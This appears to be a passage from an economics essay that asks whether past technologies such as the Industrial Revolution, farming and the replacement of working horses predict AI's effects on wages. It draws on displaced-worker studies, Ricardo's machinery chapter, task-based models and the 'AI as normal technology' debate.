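Newer versions of two other studies have similar findings. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018, revised March 2026) examines workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. These workers lost income mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. Only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) finds that technology that replaces labour predicts lower earnings for all kinds of workers exposed to it. Technology that assists workers tends to increase employment in the occupation,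 but even then the older and best-paid workers tend to lose out, probably because their experience was with the old methods.

Goldman Sachs also estimated how losing a job to technology affects pay, using four decades of American work histories. According to the CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years*, people who lost jobs to technology took a pay cut when rehired that was over 3 percent larger than that of people who lost jobs for other reasons. Their pay then grew more slowly for a decade than that of people who had never lost a job.

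All these studies follow people who have lost a job. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) instead follows everyone in Sweden who worked in 1985 in an occupation that later shrank, whether or not they lost their jobs. This is closer to what a worker in a threatened occupation would want to know. Between 1986 and 2013, these workers earned 2 to 5 percent less in total than similar workers in other occupations, a loss of about seven to seventeen months' pay. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent, or up to three years' pay.

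The Swedish findings are some of the best evidence for premise 3, that the losses along the way were small or short. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, although Edin and colleagues also found modest losses in less precise American data. Employers in many of these occupations could also reduce their workforce by hiring fewer people. If AI shrinks occupations faster than reduced hiring allows, the Pennsylvania figures may be the better guide.

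General growth in pay also protected Swedish workers in declining occupations. Median wages rose about 1.8 percent a year after inflation, or about 65 percent over the whole period, so a person could fall 5 percent behind and still be much better off than in 1985. A worker whose pay drops by 25 percent and then grows at the same rate as everybody else's would need 16 years to get back to the old wage at the Swedish rate, and 34 years at the rate Allen gives for Britain between 1830 and 1860. Allen's rate for 1800–1830 is zero, so at that rate the worker would never get back to the old wage.

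### One working life from 1800

Someone who started work at 20 in 1800 was 50 before real wages began to grow. By the time this person was 60, wages were about 9 percent higher than in 1800. The table applies Allen's rates to three people who started work thirty years apart, with the average wage in 1800 set at 100:

| Started work at 20 in | Wage at 20 | Wage at 50 | Wage at 60 | Average over the career |
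|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 100 | 100 | 109 | 101 |
| 1830 | 100 | 129 | 152 | 121 |
| 1860 | 129 | 209 | 245 | 181 |

Over forty years of work, the first person's pay averaged about 1 percent above its starting level. Even that assumes the person lived to 60, and probably not much more than half of 20-year-olds in 1800 did.

The table follows the average wage, so it doesn't reflect that people usually earn more in middle age than at 20. Other wage series show better results. In Crafts's table, purchasing power rose about 5 percent by 1830 and 16 percent by 1840.

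Even the first row is far too optimistic for a handloom weaver or a hand spinner. Only the third row fits the popular argument from the historical record, and its first wage was paid sixty years after the first wage in the first row.

### The adoption of farming

The longest adjustment on record may have followed the adoption of farming, which began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East and later in several other regions. Farming fed far more people from the same land and made cities, writing and industry possible. But many archaeologists think early farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. They ate a narrower diet and lived in crowded settlements among their own waste.

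At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up maize farming about a thousand years ago, later skeletons show more signs of infection and anaemia, and more of the tooth enamel defects that form when a child is starved or ill. Researchers estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

Estimates like that have the same weakness as Chadwick's comparison of town and country, since population growth alone can lower the average age at death. In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that skeletons are also hard to interpret because a disease must last a while to mark the bones. A marked skeleton may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years, while an unmarked one may belong to someone who died in a week. Finding more marked skeletons could therefore mean worse health or better survival.

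Height avoids some of these problems, but it depends on genes as well as childhood health, and farming often spread because farmers with different genes moved in. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes and health by combining bone measurements with ancient DNA from 167 Europeans. Relative to the height their genes predicted, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. Heights then recovered gradually over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, so by this measure adjustment would have taken several thousand years. But when the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant.

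A larger study of skeletons, published by Jay Stock and colleagues in 2023, found that farming affected height differently in different regions. In some regions, people had become shorter before farming began. In the Middle East and China, where people domesticated their own crops over a long period, height stayed about the same. A fair reading is that farming probably harmed the health of many early farmers, but that its effect varied and nobody knows its average size.

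Even the pessimistic account of farming is a poor forecast for AI. Extra food mostly supported extra people, so it did little to raise living standards, whereas in modern economies birth rates have tended to fall as incomes rise. The account is more useful as a counterexample to the argument that people adopt a technology only if it makes them better off. Farming could spread even if it made life worse, because farmers outnumbered their neighbours, and after a few generations there were too many people to go back to hunting.

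### Counting the gains of people born later

Most of the benefits of farming and of early industry went to people who were born after the worst was over. Whether their gains outweigh the earlier losses depends partly on how much a later benefit counts. Suppose that a technology costs people an amount L every year for 30 years, and then gives their successors an amount G every year for ever. If the value of a benefit shrinks at a discount rate of r for each year of delay, the gains outweigh the losses when

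G / L > (1 + r)³⁰ − 1

To offset the losses, the yearly gain has to be only 35 percent of the yearly loss at a discount rate of 1 percent, but 3.3 times the yearly loss at 5 percent. At a rate of zero, any permanent gain eventually outweighs the losses.

A discount rate of 5 percent is reasonable for one person's lost pay, because money received early can earn interest. It is much harder to justify for welfare, because a child's illness is just as bad in a later century. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that discounting later people's enjoyments was ethically indefensible. On that view, the gains from industrialisation easily outweigh the losses, and someone who thinks AI will bring large permanent gains could accept decades of losses first.

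But gains can outweigh losses without compensating the people who lost. The philosopher John Rawls objected to adding up benefits across a society as if they all went to one person. A weaver who died poor in 1835 got nothing from the high wages of 1900. He may have cared a great deal about his children's prospects, but unlike the many emigrants who chose hardship for their children's sake, he had no choice, and many weavers' children were poor too.

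It is also odd to say that industrialisation made people in 1900 better off. It changed where people lived, whom they married and when they had children, so most of those alive in 1900 would never have been born without it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous. We can still say that later people had better lives than earlier ones, and that is a good reason to welcome industrialisation. But these were different people, and the ones who lost out are still uncompensated.

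Later generations can pay part of the cost if a government borrows to help the losers now and richer taxpayers repay the debt later. In 1835, for example, Parliament borrowed £15 million towards the £20 million it had promised slave owners as compensation for abolishing slavery in most British colonies. The Treasury finished repaying the debt in 2015. The people who had been enslaved received none of the money, and Parliament did not borrow to help the handloom weavers.

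## Why wages eventually rose

British workers' pay did eventually rise, and by most estimates the rise was steady from the late 1830s. That is a reason to expect the same from a new technology only if whatever raised pay then can still raise it now. Economists disagree about the cause. The main candidates are saving, cheaper goods, new kinds of work, competition between employers, and workers' political power, each of which could raise pay only under certain conditions.

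### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1819, David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* saying that he had been wrong.

Ricardo's old argument was a good one. If new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people want only twice as many, half the stocking makers lose their jobs. But the owner of the capital that employed them will still want to use it, so he hires them to make something else. Ricardo thought buyers would always want something else, because people can eat only so much, but their desire for clothes, furniture and other comforts has no obvious limit.

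He now saw that the capital might not be available to hire anyone. In his example, an employer who farms and makes basic goods has a capital of £20,000. Buildings and tools account for £7,000. The other £13,000 is a stock of food and necessaries, which he uses to pay his workers during the year. They produce £15,000 worth of the same goods, he consumes £2,000 as his 10 percent profit, and £13,000 remains for the next year's wages. Then one year he sets half the workers to building a machine:

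| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |
| Value of the machine | – | £7,500 | £7,500 |

The owner's capital is still worth £20,000, but £7,500 of it is now a machine, which he can't use to pay wages, so the amount he can spend on labour has fallen by 58 percent. From then on, the machine and the remaining workers need to produce just £7,500 worth of goods a year, half the old output, to give him the same profit.

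Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, work out what Ricardo must have been assuming to explain why the capitalist in his example would build a machine that leaves his profit unchanged. In one version that fits Ricardo's numbers, the machine works only on better-quality land. The first farmer to use it expects an extra profit, but competition for that land then passes the gain to landlords as higher rent. If the landlords spend it on things made entirely by hand, £8,250 a year in extra rent would create enough work to replace all the lost jobs, but it might not if those things also take machinery to make.

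Ricardo did not want Britain to discourage machinery, because owners would then take their capital abroad. He said his example assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, while real inventions came gradually and mostly used new savings rather than money already going to wages. Machines also made goods cheaper, so owners could save more and eventually hire more people. He thought these savings "must soon" make up for the loss.

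"Soon" could mean many years. If the owner in the example saved a fifth of his profits, roughly the rate in Allen's model of Engels' pause, and spent all the savings on wages, he would need about 16 years to restore the original £13,000. He would need longer if he spent some of the savings on machines.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think events changed Ricardo's mind. He had read a similar argument by the economist John Barton in 1817 and rejected it. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief, while handloom weavers were protesting about their pay. Acemoglu and Johnson use figures in which a weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a steeper early fall than Allen's account suggests.

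If the weavers persuaded Ricardo, he may have blamed machinery for a fall in their wages that had mostly other causes. Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and 240,000 handloom weavers. Even if each power loom did the work of two weavers, the looms did only about a tenth of the weaving. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 56,000 since 1806, and the end of the war with France had sent soldiers and sailors home to look for work. His logic doesn't depend on the weavers, though. It shows that a machine can be profitable for its owner while reducing the demand for labour, and that recovery then depends on new saving.

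### Displacement, cheaper output and new tasks

Modern economists often describe the same problem in terms of tasks. Producing almost anything involves many tasks, some done by people and others by machines. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it are displaced, and labour's share of income falls. But output also becomes cheaper. Customers buy more of it or have money left over for other things, and firms then need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.

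*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) adds a third effect, which is that technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage. These tasks bring labour back into production, so they always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

An invented example shows how the three effects combine. Machines take over a tenth of the work people do, which lowers the labour share from 60 to 54 percent:

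| | Labour share | Output per worker | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Machines slightly cheaper than workers | 54% | 103 | 55.6 |
| Machines much cheaper than workers | 54% | 120 | 64.8 |
| Machines much cheaper, and new tasks | 60% | 120 | 72 |

Output per worker has to grow by more than 11 percent to offset the smaller share. A mediocre machine is therefore worse for workers than an excellent one, because it can displace as many people while adding much less to output.

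Acemoglu and Johnson use this account to explain why weavers first gained from machines and then lost. Cheap yarn had created work in weaving, the next stage of production. But when the power loom arrived, the closest related trade, spinning, had already been mechanised. Cheaper cloth created few jobs elsewhere either, because clothing was a small part of household spending. They write that many displaced spinners took up weaving, but the parish reports Schneider studied show that women in much of the country found no such replacement.

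On their account, new tasks mattered little until the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Railways and heavy industry then needed people to do work that hadn't existed before, and factories hired more people for design, repair and clerical work. American methods based on standard parts created technical jobs for people without a craftsman's training.

In this account too, capital limits how much automation can raise pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves that, under constant returns to scale, the highest wage an economy can pay depends only on how much capital it has per worker. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) has a related result, in which automation raises wages as long as labour is scarce relative to capital.

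New tasks may not keep pace with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American industries and concluded that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks had appeared, and productivity had grown more slowly.

### How much work is new since 1940

The best evidence on new kinds of work comes from the US census. People describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of roughly 30,000 job titles. Managers add a new title if clerks see it often enough and it is distinct from those already in the index. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of this index, leaving out titles that only reworded old ones. It estimates that roughly 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The figure was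 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers.

The Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues had to estimate it. If 300 of an occupation's 500 titles are new and the occupation employs a million people, they assume that 600,000 of them do new work. When they checked the method against complete records for 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but by less than the method implies. The method may therefore overcount people doing new work, at least while the titles are young. But the Bureau also leaves obsolete titles in the index, which makes old work look more common than it is. The true figure could be well above or below 60 percent, but new work is clearly a large part of the total.

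Autor and colleagues say that a new job title often means new expertise in an old activity, or a small trade that has grown. The index gained "Tattooer" in 1950 and "Sommelier" in 2010, but people had done both jobs long before. So it would be wrong to say that 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

Their findings on where new work comes from matter more for a forecast. They compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's tasks and job titles. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning an invention that improves or extends what workers offer, if it resembled the job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails,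 for instance, matched an occupation that includes nail technicians. A patent could count as both automation and augmentation.

New job titles tended to appear in occupations exposed to augmentation. Automation did not produce new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and got the same result. New work also depended on demand. It appeared more slowly in occupations hurt by Chinese imports, and faster where changes in the population's age mix raised demand for a service.

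This weakens the common claim that automation creates new jobs. Inventions that automate work and inventions that create new work have tended to affect the same occupations, so it is easy to credit automation with jobs that the other kind created. If inventors turned mostly to automation, the past record of new work would be a poor guide to future job creation, even if output grew quickly.

The new jobs have also changed. Between 1940 and 1980, many were in middle-paid factory and office work. Since 1980 they have mostly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. For people without a college education, low-paid personal and health services replaced most of the missing middle-paid work. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced the demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not raised it more strongly than before.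 They warn that their measures are too rough to confirm this.

### When new technology must raise the average wage

Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning take a more abstract approach in their 2019 article *Robot Arithmetic*. They show that under certain conditions new technology has to raise the average wage, whether it replaces workers or assists them. Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, a talk about the work, begins with a simple version:

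total wages = output − cost of capital × amount of capital

The cost of capital is what a firm pays each year, in interest and wear, for every pound's worth of machines and buildings. In this invented example, 100 workers start with £40,000 of capital, and a new method needs twice as much:

| | Old method | New method, capital costs 10% | New method, capital costs 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | £40,000 | £80,000 | £80,000 |
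| Output | £10,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Paid for capital | £4,000 | £8,000 | £9,600 |
| Total wages | £6,000 | £7,000 | £5,400 |
| Labour share | 60% | 47% | 36% |

In the middle column, the extra capital costs £4,000 and adds £5,000 of output. Investors get only the usual return on it, because anyone can supply more capital at that price. Firms compete for workers and bid up wages until workers receive the remaining £1,000. Pay therefore rises by a sixth, even though the labour share falls.

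In the last column, everyone wants more capital at once, and its cost rises from 10 to 12 percent. Workers together now earn £600 less than they did under the old method, when capital cost 10 percent. Firms still use the new method, because at 12 percent a firm using the old one could pay only £5,200 in wages and would lose its workers.

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the central idea to a 1965 book by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon also saw the exception, which is that technology could lower wages if it needed so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply. Something close to this happens in Ricardo's example and in Allen's model. The theorem assumes that this problem won't occur, so it doesn't refute either of them. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had a model in which the result fails, because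 the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its price.

The full theory allows for many goods and many types of worker, and gives three results. New technology cannot make every type of worker worse off. It must raise the average wage if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which Caselli and Manning say has been happening. And if people can move freely between occupations in the long run, it must benefit every type of worker. These results rest on several assumptions:

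| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Doubling all labour and capital doubles output | Another scarce input, such as land, whose owners could take the gains |
| Firms compete fully, or their profit margins stay the same | Technology that gives firms more power to raise prices or hold down pay |
| The interest rate stays the same | A shortage of savings that raises the return on capital |
| Investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods (for the average-wage result) | Owners of existing machines gaining because their machines become more valuable |
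| The economy has fully adjusted both before and after the change | Losses during the adjustment period, however long it lasts |

The second result is about an average over workers, and Manning points out that the only winners might be a very small group. The result also compares two settled economies and leaves out the transition between them, which a 60-year-old weaver would not have outlived.

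The third result is much stronger, but it depends on people being able to change occupations freely. Manning offers some evidence that they can over several decades. Between 1980 and 2012, employment in American occupations grew or shrank enormously while their relative pay changed little, presumably because young people stopped entering the shrinking ones. This evidence doesn't show what happened to the people already in those occupations. An occupation's pay could hold up well even if laid-off workers, like those in the Pennsylvania study, moved to other work and took a permanent pay cut.

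### Votes, unions and factory laws

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that even helpful technology would not have been enough to raise wages. Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had quit other local employers. If workers can't leave for a better offer, a machine can make them more productive without raising their pay. The Suffolk yarn makers who met each year to fix the spinners' rate had the same kind of power over pay.

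On this view, pay rose after about 1850 because workers gained votes and stronger unions as well as new tasks. Factory laws improved conditions and stopped mills from employing very young children. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* describes earlier steps, including an 1832 reform that gave cities such as Manchester seats in Parliament and an 1833 act that sent inspectors into factories. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's research summary, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, makes the stronger claim that new technology raises wages only when workers have enough power.

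The dates don't fit that stronger claim. In Crafts's figures, output per worker rose 32 percent between 1830 and 1860, and workers' purchasing power rose 35 percent. The reform of 1832 had given the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions lacked secure legal status until the 1870s. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves accept that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s.

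Productivity and prices explain much of the timing without any change in workers' power. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, uses Crafts's figures to argue that pay grew slowly because productivity did. If product wages roughly kept up with productivity, as Crafts found, stronger unions would have had few extra gains to claim. Expensive food and rapid population growth also held back living standards. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) suggests that even slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given how fast the population was growing.

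Acemoglu and Johnson's best example of productivity rising without higher pay is the cotton mills. Factory workers earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820, and their real wages rose little until about 1850, although cotton was the most innovative industry in the country. Weak bargaining power is one explanation, but wages could have stayed flat even if no employer had unusual power. The mills mostly needed people with little training, and could attract them by paying about as much as other jobs did. Competition between mills then passed the savings from higher productivity on to buyers of yarn and cloth.

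The case that institutions raised wages is stronger after 1860. Allen estimates that real wages then grew much faster than output per worker, as one would expect if unions were winning workers a larger share. But cheap grain from North America arrived in the same decades and would also have raised real wages. On this evidence, productivity and food prices probably did more than workers' power to start the rise in pay, though workers' power may have done more to sustain it.

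Voting rights and factory laws probably did more for workers' welfare than for their wages. A law that keeps an eight-year-old out of a mill may reduce the family's income and still leave the child much better off. Higher wages alone also couldn't get workers clean water or sewers, because towns had to build those systems.

### Conditions that could fail

An optimist who expects AI to repeat the rise in pay needs most of these conditions to hold again, or something to take their place:

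1. People stayed better than machines at many tasks, so cheaper output increased the demand for their work. This fails if machines can do those other tasks too.
2. Inventors kept creating new work for people. It could stop if they concentrate on automation, or if machines do the new work from the start.
3. Savings eventually caught up with the demand for capital. In Allen's account of Britain this took decades, and a technology that needs a great deal of capital quickly could cause another shortage.
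4. No other scarce input absorbed the gains. British landowners' share of income fell on Crafts's figures, but owners of land, energy or minerals could do better next time.
5. Competition passed most of the gains to buyers and workers. It would pass on less if a few firms controlled the technology, or if workers had few employers to choose from.
6. Workers, or at least their children, could move into growing occupations. Hand spinners often couldn't, and a faster change would leave less time to retrain or to wait for a new generation.
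7. The things workers bought did not keep getting more expensive relative to the things they made. Food did so in Britain before the 1840s, and housing or care could do so in a rich country.
8. Workers gained enough political power to improve conditions that wages alone could not. If employers stop needing workers, a strike is no longer much of a threat, and workers would have to rely more on their votes.

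## Which past cases AI should be compared with

Looking up how similar technologies turned out and expecting the same again is a respectable way to forecast, and often the best one, but somebody has to decide which technologies are similar. An optimist could argue that this method may be safer than checking such conditions one at a time, because people have feared new machines since before Ricardo and the general ruin they predicted has never come.

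### Why forecasters look at similar cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. Each member guessed how much longer the work would take, and every guess fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on school courses how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had known this and still guessed less than 30 months, but the team took eight years.

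Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in a 1993 paper. They used "inside view" to mean reasoning from the details of a case, and "outside view" to mean starting from the results of similar cases. Those similar cases are the reference class. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, later turned the outside view into a procedure for planners. He and his colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that nine in ten had cost more than forecast, with rail projects exceeding their forecasts by an average of 45 percent. So someone who hears that a new railway line will cost £1 billion should start from £1.45 billion, before learning anything about the route.

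The outside view is often more accurate because plans mostly fail for reasons the planners didn't think of, and past results include the effects of those reasons. It works best when there are many similar cases, all measured the same way. Railways come close to meeting these conditions, but technologies comparable to AI do not.

### One case, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a man of 60 who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Men of 60, smokers and marathon runners all have different death rates, and there may be too few marathon-running smokers to give a useful rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises not only for people who define probability as a frequency, but also, in different versions, for the other main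 accounts of probability. One of these treats probability as a person's degree of belief, so calling a forecast about AI a personal judgement doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because the narrowest class contains only AI, whose results are not yet known, and each broader class adds cases that resemble it less. This helps explain why people who disagree about AI often disagree about history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether advanced AI will transform society is mainly a philosophical one about how technological change works, and only secondarily about the technology.

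Five classes come up most often:

| Class | Members | Number of cases | Forecast for AI | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inventions | Everything from zips to vaccines | Millions | Little effect on anybody | AI already matters more than almost every member |
| General-purpose technologies | Writing, steam, electricity, computers | 24 on one well-known list | Much higher average income, over decades | None of them could do most thinking tasks |
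| Labour-replacing machines | Spinning machines, power looms, dial telephones, tractors | Perhaps a few dozen with good evidence | Lasting losses for many displaced workers, gains for most later ones | Each machine took over a narrow set of tasks |
| Changes in the economy's growth rate | Farming, industry | 2 | Output grows many times faster, with no clear forecast for the average person | Two cases are too few |
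| Working horses after the engine | Horses on farms and in cities | 1 | Demand for human work collapses | People own property, vote and learn new jobs |

The popular argument from the record usually conflates the top two rows. "Technology" suggests the enormous class of all inventions, but the examples are always steam and electricity, and few technologies have been like those.

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the list of 24 general-purpose technologies in 2005. It runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology and includes ways of organising work, such as the factory and mass production. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three features of a general-purpose technology: industries of all kinds use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts other inventions. AI has all three. But these features concern only how widely and deeply a technology changes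 production. A technology with all three could raise wages, lower them or pollute the water supply, so knowing that AI is a general-purpose technology supports a forecast of higher output much better than a forecast of who will gain.

The economist Robin Hanson looks instead at the few times when growth itself sped up. On Hanson's rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 67 times faster with industry. A third change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. This pattern is weak evidence because it has only two points, one of which depends on guesses about prehistoric population. Still, these are the only two past changes as large as transformative AI would be by definition.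 Ordinary people gained slowly from industry, and it is doubtful that they gained from farming, given what skeletons suggest about early farmers' health.

### People and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which tractors had first made less important on farms and then replaced. The comparison is apt because new technology had increased demand for horses for a long time before that. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, about seventy years after the first passenger railways. A forecast of demand for horses based on the effects of steam would have been right until the internal combustion engine arrived. By 1924 fewer than two million horses were at work in Britain. The number of horses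 and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

Clark also points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage didn't cover the cost of feed. Comparative advantage likewise doesn't guarantee that people's wages will cover their living costs.

Some of the differences between people and horses protect people's incomes but not their wages. People own houses, shares and pensions, so they can gain from machines that replace them, and they can vote to tax the machines' owners. This protection is unequal, since many people own very little and some can't vote.

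People can also learn new kinds of work. A horse could do little more than pull and carry, but a farm labourer's daughter could become a typist. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that people moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, and that it is hard to say where they would move next if machines took over brain work too. Some customers will still want a human nurse or priest, much as riders still want horses, and that demand may be much larger than it was for horses.

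Finally, breeders stopped producing horses that nobody needed. Those alive today are mostly kept for riding and racing, and probably live better than a London cab horse did in 1900. Average welfare among horses may well have risen, partly because most working horses were slaughtered and not replaced. Nobody expects the human population to adjust to the demand for labour in that way. The history of horses is therefore a poor basis for predicting human poverty, but it is a reasonable warning that demand that has risen for a long time can stop rising once a machine can do the rest of the job.

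### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a careful case for expecting AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates inventing AI methods from turning them into useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products and adapting to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid progress in AI methods doesn't change the economy equally fast. They expect transformative effects to take decades and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

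Electricity is the usual precedent for AI. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if its capabilities advance rapidly. As evidence, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. They also deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their claim is about the steps that lead from a new capability to a change in people's lives. This makes it more useful than a bare analogy, because critics can challenge each step.

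The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not cautious institutions like hospitals. A doctor can consult a chatbot as she would a colleague, without a committee's approval or a training course. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys asked different questions, but a gap that wide suggests that neither side knows well how fast even current AI is spreading.

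The more serious disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. AI companies are the boldest adopters of AI and have few regulators to satisfy. If recursive self-improvement worked there, capabilities could improve rapidly while the rest of the economy was still learning to use earlier systems, and the new systems might then help remove the obstacles to adoption elsewhere. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both camps wrote in November 2025, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate sharply at about the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual yearly gains.

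Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as drug trials. But in a footnote to their 2025 guide, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, this exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs, though he doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

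A great deal therefore depends on how close the feedback loop is. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which also changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is decent evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme alone. It is much weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because the loop requires only that each generation of AI helps the next arrive sooner, and an agent that can't write a good paper can still write code and run experiments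 for researchers.

Adoption outside the laboratories looks ordinary so far. Thompson noted in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, that American growth was average, unemployment was under 5 percent, and even radiologists were still gaining jobs and pay. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to historians in November, calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring. But more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July titled "We Must Act Now", according to *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026). CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) summarises the statement as warning of a change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution and happen far faster.

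*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with past technologies, and this seems correct even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how gradual AI's effects will be. Engines replaced horses even though it took about half a century. The speed of adoption affects how much time people have to adjust, which matters a great deal to anyone in mid-career, but it doesn't determine what work is left at the end.

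A technology can also be "normal" and still do serious harm. Spinning machines were a normal technology, and they wiped out hand spinning. Thompson's list of what is normal for a new technology includes financial bubbles, monopolies, and years of unsafe mines and meatpacking plants before regulators catch up.

### How little a clean record proves

Some people draw a different lesson from general-purpose technologies, which is that none of them has ended in global catastrophe, so AI probably won't either. The number of cases puts a limit on how much comfort this can give. Suppose there have been 24 cases, each independent of the others and each with the same unknown chance of catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, then estimates the chance for the next case as

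(catastrophes so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2) = 1/26

which is 3.8 percent. Another approach is to ask how high the risk could be without making the clean record surprising. If p is the risk per technology, the chance of 24 clean results is (1 − p)²⁴, and this falls to 5 percent when p is 11.7 percent. That figure, about 12 percent, is the 95 percent upper bound. The result changes a lot with the number of cases:

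| Clean cases | Laplace's estimate for the next case | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 78% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 24 | 3.8% | 12% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

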